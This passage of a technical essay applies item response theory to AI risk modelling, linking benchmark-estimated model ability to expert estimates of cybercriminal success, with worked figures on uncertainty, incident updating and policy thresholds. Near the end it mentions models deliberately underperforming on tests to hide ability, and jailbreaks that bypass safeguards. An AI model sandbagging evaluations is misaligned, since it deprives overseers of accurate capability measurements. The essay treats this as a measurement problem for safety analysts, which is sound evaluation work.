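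A reasonable compromise is to calibrate general and harm-relevant items on one scale, use the general items to stabilize the ability estimates, and show the experts only the harm-relevant items. This works if a single ability accounts for performance on both. Jin and colleagues fixed every item's discrimination at 1 because 12 models were too few to estimate thousands of discriminations separately. An analyst with a similar number of models would have to do the same or use strong priors.

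### Describing an ability level to experts

A cybersecurity expert can't say what θ = 1 implies for a criminal group, so the analyst has to translate it into tasks. Under the two-parameter formula, a model reaches SaferAI's standard of about 90% success on a task when its ability is

θ = *b* + ln(9)/*a* ≈ *b* + 2.2/*a*

For a 90% chance of success on a task with difficulty *b* = 0 and discrimination *a* = 1.5, a model needs an ability of 1.46. Discrimination can matter more than difficulty. A task with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2 requires an ability of 2.1 for the same chance of success, while an easier task with *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.6 requires 3.7. Sorting tasks by difficulty therefore doesn't always sort them by the ability a model needs to solve them reliably.

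The expert would learn more from a list of success rates on several tasks. The next table shows such lists for four tasks, all with *a* = 1.5. It pairs each difficulty with a human working time, as Liu and colleagues do. The last column gives the experts' average estimate for the attack step.

| Ability θ | 10-minute task (*b* = 0) | 23-minute task (*b* = 1) | 51-minute task (*b* = 2) | 115-minute task (*b* = 3) | Group's chance of success |
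|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 5% | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 82% | 50% | 18% | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 50% | 63% |

The experts would read the actual tasks, since two tasks that each take 51 minutes can require very different skills. They also need to know whether retrying helps. If each attempt independently has an 18% chance of success, a criminal who tries ten times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, which could change the answers in the last column a lot.

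### Fitting the curve

A convenient curve for a probability is

*g*(θ) = *L* + (*U* − *L*)σ(*k*(θ − *m*))

Here *L* is the chance of success with a useless model, *U* is the ceiling, *m* is the ability at which the curve is halfway between them, and *k* sets the steepness. The estimates in the table fit

*g*(θ) = 0.25 + 0.40σ(2(θ − 1.5))

to within half a percentage point. The chance starts at 25%, reaches 45% at an ability of 1.5, and levels off at 65%. Around the midpoint, one unit of ability adds about 20 points.

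A close fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the experts gave only five estimates. An analyst who distrusts the formula can instead connect the estimates with straight lines. If an estimate is lower than the one before it when it should be higher, the analyst can replace both with their average. In SaferAI's pilot, for example, one group's estimates of 42% and 39% for successive tasks would both become 40.5%.

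If an expert's harm estimate falls as model ability rises, the analyst should find out why before smoothing out the drop. The expert may have misread the question, or may believe that a somewhat better model would lead criminals to try more ambitious plans and fail. In the second case, a curve that always rises misrepresents the expert's view.

For harm parameters without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, fitting the logarithm makes sense. Fitting a separate curve for each expert preserves their disagreement, which an average would hide.

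### Averaging over uncertainty

Suppose a new model takes the test and has an estimated ability of 1.0. If the analyst ignores the uncertainty in this estimate, *g* is 0.25 + 0.40 × σ(2(1.0 − 1.5)) = 0.25 + 0.40 × σ(−1) = 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.269, or 35.8%.

The ability is only an estimate, however. If *p*(θ) describes how plausible each ability is after the test, the average chance of success is

E[*g*(θ)] = ∫ *g*(θ)*p*(θ) dθ

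In practice, the computer draws several thousand plausible abilities, calculates *g* for each, and averages the results. The next table assumes that the uncertainty about ability follows a bell curve centered on 1.0.

| Standard deviation of θ | Average chance of success | Chance over the middle 95% of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% | 27% to 54% |
| 1.0 | 39.1% | 25% to 63% |

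Uncertainty raises the average because the curve steepens at θ = 1.0, so an ability one unit higher than expected adds more than one a unit lower takes away. The effect reverses above the midpoint. For a model with an estimated ability of 2.0, a standard deviation of 1.0 lowers the average from 54.2% to 50.9%. The average changes by a few points in either case, but the range in the last column may change a decision.

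The effect grows when several parts of a risk model depend on the same ability. Suppose an attack has two steps and both follow the curve *g*. If the ability is exactly 1.0, the chance of completing both is 0.358², or 12.8%. If the ability estimate has a standard deviation of 1.0, multiplying the average chances for the two steps gives 15.3%. The correct figure is 16.7%, because a model that is better than expected is better at both steps, so high values are multiplied by high values. A simulation therefore has to use the same draw of θ for every step and average only the final result.

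Murray and colleagues note that when one cause affects several steps in a Bayesian network, the modeler can give those steps a common parent node, though they left such shared causes out of their cyberattack models for simplicity. Latent ability, θ, could be that parent.

The harm estimate should also include the experts' uncertainty. If each draw combines one value of θ with one expert's curve, the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about both the model's ability and what that ability implies for harm.

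### Updating with incidents

Real attacks could eventually correct the experts. Let *N* be the number of successful attacks that an organization records in a year, and let the *exposure* be the number of companies it monitors. A simple statistical model treats *N* as a Poisson count, the standard choice for events that occur independently, with

ln(expected *N*) = α + βθ + ln(exposure)

Here θ is the ability of the best model that attackers could use that year. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the attack rate by e^β.

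Suppose an organization monitors 10,000 companies and records 40 attacks in a year when θ is 0, then 60 in a year when θ is 1. The estimate of β is ln(60/40), or 0.41, which means the attack rate rises 50% per unit of θ. Its standard error is √(1/40 + 1/60), or 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from almost no rise to a factor of 2.2. The exposure term matters because monitoring often expands. If the organization had covered 15,000 companies in the second year, the same 60 attacks would mean the attack rate had not risen.

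The experts' curve provides a starting point for β. Between abilities of 0 and 1, *g* rises from 26.9% to 35.8%, a factor of 1.33, so the predicted β is ln 1.33, or 0.29. Suppose the analyst gives this prediction a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging the prediction and the incident estimate, each weighted by its inverse variance, gives a β of 0.37. This corresponds to a factor of 1.44 per unit of ability, with a 95% interval from about 1.04 to 2.0.

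This revises the attack rate, but not necessarily *g*. The count depends on how many attacks criminals attempt, how many succeed and how many victims report. If the true rate rose by 50% and the chance of success by 33%, attempts may have risen by about 13%, or reporting may have improved. Someone would also have to count the failed attempts to revise *g*.

Cause and effect are even harder to separate, because other trends rise along with θ. Murray and colleagues recommend tracking the best open-weight and closed models separately, because attackers can use them in different ways. It would also help to compare types of attack that AI is expected to make easier with types it is not. Attacks often come in bursts, as when many criminals exploit the same software flaw, so a distribution that allows extra variation, such as the negative binomial, would give more realistic error bars.

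Bayesian updating is a recognized way to combine such evidence. Jackson and colleagues list benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior) and observed incidents among the data that could refine a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues consider AI-specific incident reports still too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, but they hope large effects will provide evidence sooner. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can reliably solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise so much that companies monitoring cybercrime should be able to see the change.

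For very rare catastrophes, the best data available may be a count of zero events. If no attack occurs in ten years, the 95% upper limit on a constant attack rate is about 0.3 a year. That limit depends on the abilities attackers had during those years, so it is weak evidence about the risk from a much stronger model.

### Comparison with the simpler methods

An analyst could also fit a curve to percent correct or keep SaferAI's hardest-task rule. The next table compares the three methods.

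| | Percent correct | Hardest-task rule | Latent ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success on hard tasks | Counts the same as success on easy tasks | Doesn't count until success is reliable | Raises the estimate, depending on discrimination |
| New benchmark | Experts must give new estimates | Experts must give new estimates | The curve carries over if enough models link the benchmarks |
| Uncertainty | The usual formula fails at 0% and 100% | The analyst can assign probabilities to several tasks | The analyst averages over θ |
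| Explaining a level to experts | Easy to state but hard to picture | Easiest | Requires a table of success rates |
| Cost | Lowest | Expert time | Expert time and answers from many models |

Partial success can make a large difference. In the example, a model needs an ability of 1.46 to reliably solve the 10-minute task and 2.46 to reliably solve the 23-minute task. The hardest-task rule puts every model between those abilities at the same level, but under the curve their chances of success range from 44% to 60%.

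If all models take the same items and the items discriminate equally, an analyst could fit a harm curve to percent correct that is just as good as one fitted to latent ability. Some percent-correct methods don't need a curve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on a safety benchmark by how common the tested situations are and how severe the harm is. This is easy to explain and check, but it assumes that doubling the failure rate doubles the harm. The result also depends on which items the benchmark includes.

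The hardest-task rule can represent uncertainty better than SaferAI's published results might suggest. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models allow each possible hardest task to have its own probability, which can reflect doubt about an AI model's capability or attackers' use of several models. For their main results, they gave one task a probability of 100%.

The rule's main strength is that experts can inspect a single concrete task. A profile such as "82%, 50%, 18% and 5%" takes more effort to interpret, and some experts may ignore most of it. Testing both formats on the same panel would be worthwhile before choosing one.

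The work required depends on how often benchmarks change. Completing one of SaferAI's risk models can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and the analyst must ask them again if the benchmark is replaced. If the estimates depend on latent ability instead, the analyst can place the new tasks on the old scale and keep the curve. This saves the experts a lot of work, but someone must first run enough models on both benchmarks to link them. If the harm depends on two separate abilities, the experts' work multiplies as it would with two benchmarks under SaferAI's method.

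### Thresholds on a scale that moves

Suppose that a company decides to add safeguards when the criminal group's chance of success reaches 50%. On the example's curve, this happens at θ = 1.76. The company writes that number into its policy, and a year later someone recalibrates the items on a stronger and more varied group of models. The new group's average ability is 0.6 on the old scale, and its standard deviation is 1.25. If the new scale sets these to 0 and 1, then

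θ_new = (θ_old − 0.6)/1.25

The threshold should now be 0.92. If the company leaves it at 1.76, the policy won't take effect until a model reaches 2.8 on the old scale, where the chance of success is already 62%. For the incident formula to make the same predictions as before, the new β must be 1.25 times the old one, and the new α must be the old α plus 0.6 times the old β.

The remedy is to tie every new scale to fixed anchors. Jin and colleagues plan to keep some questions whenever they replace the others, and to calibrate the new questions against the ones they kept. They have tested this only on artificial data, because they have not yet replaced any questions. Epoch AI instead fixes the index values of two models. Two anchor models are enough to set the zero and the unit of a scale, but they can't keep the spacing elsewhere on the scale from changing. Anchor questions can also become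 unreliable, for example if they leak into training data, so analysts need enough of them to notice when one has shifted relative to the others.

Tying the experts' estimates to the task profiles is safer than tying them to values of θ. After a refit, the analyst can find the ability at which a model would match each profile on the anchor tasks and fit the curve again through those points, without going back to the experts. A company can also define its policy threshold by task performance, such as "solves these anchor tasks at least half the time".

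The policy should also state how much uncertainty is acceptable. If a model's estimated ability is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that it is already above the threshold of 1.76 is about 7%. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the chance is about 23%. A rule based only on the estimate would treat the two cases alike and would reward a developer for testing less thoroughly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that no single benchmark can show whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk. Improving one benchmark's scale doesn't remove that limitation.

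### Above the hardest task

Nothing in the data supports the curve beyond the hardest calibrated task. Suppose that the experts had stopped at an ability of 2. The curve

*g*(θ) = 0.25 + 0.65σ(1.42(θ − 2.14))

would then have matched their four estimates to within about one percentage point, almost as well as the original. At an ability of 4, the original curve gives 65% and this one gives 86%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of ceiling, 65% or 90%. The incident formula is worse in this respect, because it has no ceiling and keeps multiplying the rate by the same factor.

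The ability estimate has the same problem when a model solves every task. Epoch AI's index treats any benchmark score above 99.9% as 99.9% before fitting, because its formula can't handle a perfect score. This keeps the calculation working but adds no information about how much more the model could do.

The harm estimate should then be a lower bound too. For example, if the test shows only that the model's ability is at least 3, and the experts' curve is right, the group's chance of success is at least 63%. Getting more than a lower bound requires harder tasks that some models fail.

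SaferAI's method has an advantage here because its experts can consider a model that solves tasks no existing model has solved, while IRT can't reliably place such tasks on its difficulty scale. An analyst could use Liu and colleagues' line to estimate provisional difficulties for these tasks from the time they take humans, then ask the experts about those levels too, although the uncertainty would be large.

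### When the score misses the danger

A precise estimate of general ability can still miss the skill that limits attackers. The analyst can estimate that skill separately, though someone has to build a test of it if none exists. The analyst can then use both abilities to predict the model's success at the harm-relevant tasks, and let *g* depend on that prediction. This way, experts need to give estimates for only five levels of predicted success instead of 25 combinations of the two abilities, but the tasks have to depend on each skill about as much as a real attack does.

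Other failures make a model look less dangerous than it is. In Jin and colleagues' knowledge test, an empty or unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer, so a model that declines to answer gets a lower ability estimate. Suppose a model with a true ability of 2 takes 40 items with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5. It should solve 82% of them. If it refuses a quarter of the items at random, its score falls to 61% and its estimated ability to 1.31. The harm estimate drops from 54% to 41%, even if an attacker could get around every refusal.

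It is better to measure ability with as few refusals as possible and to account for safeguards separately. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model's dangerous capabilities. They left it out of their estimates because even leading models remained vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around safeguards. In the example, the factor should multiply only the uplift, since a group without the model still succeeds 25% of the time. With a 50% chance of access, the estimate for a model with an ability of 2 is 25% + 0.5 × (54.2% − 25%), or about 40%.

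Jin and colleagues' results show why a separate factor is needed. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent attempts to extract harmful help. When models with stronger resistance did comply, they gave answers that were no less usable. Jin and colleagues report these measurements side by side without adding them up. They point out that their score for harmful content is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

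Weak prompts, missing tools and too little time to reason can also lower the estimate. To counter this, evaluators can put about as much effort into the test as a determined attacker would, try several setups, and report the best result along with the others.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct. A new model that has always underperformed evenly across all items could pass the checks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, because its pattern of answers would look normal and there would be no earlier estimate for comparison. Statistical analysis of its answers alone cannot solve this problem.

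An analyst can at least include in the harm estimate the possibility that the test understated the model's ability. If there is a 20% chance that it did so by one unit, then with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average chance of success rises from 37% to 40%. The 20% is a judgment based on little data, and it affects every parameter that depends on θ. Murray and colleagues expect that this kind of error would matter more than any other parameter if they added it to their risk models.

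### Disagreement about what the tasks imply

Experts can use latent ability to judge more exactly what a model can do, but they still have to judge what that means for a criminal group. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot gave estimates of 58% and 33% for the same 244-minute challenge, so even knowing θ exactly would have left a gap of 25 points.

Experts' own confidence is a poor guide to whom to believe. In the ransomware panel, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts gave estimates far from the others' without seeming any less sure.

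Trials with people can help an analyst choose between the curves. Suppose 50 people attempt a safe version of the attack step using a model at that level, and 20 succeed. This result is about 15 times as probable if the true chance of success is 33% as if it is 58%. An analyst who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the lower estimate a weight of about 94%.

Vaccaro and colleagues want to use such trials sparingly. Their regression would forecast uplift for each new version of a model, and researchers would run trials as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a set limit. An analyst could use θ instead of the raw benchmark scores in that regression, and the trial results would gradually replace the experts' curve.

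The trial has to resemble a real attack, however, because another isolated puzzle would not address the objections of the experts who gave the lower estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking first that results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks. They propose, as a minimum standard, that the prediction account for more than 25% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Nobody can ethically run the final comparison with a real attack, so some of the disagreement will remain until enough incidents have occurred to settle it.
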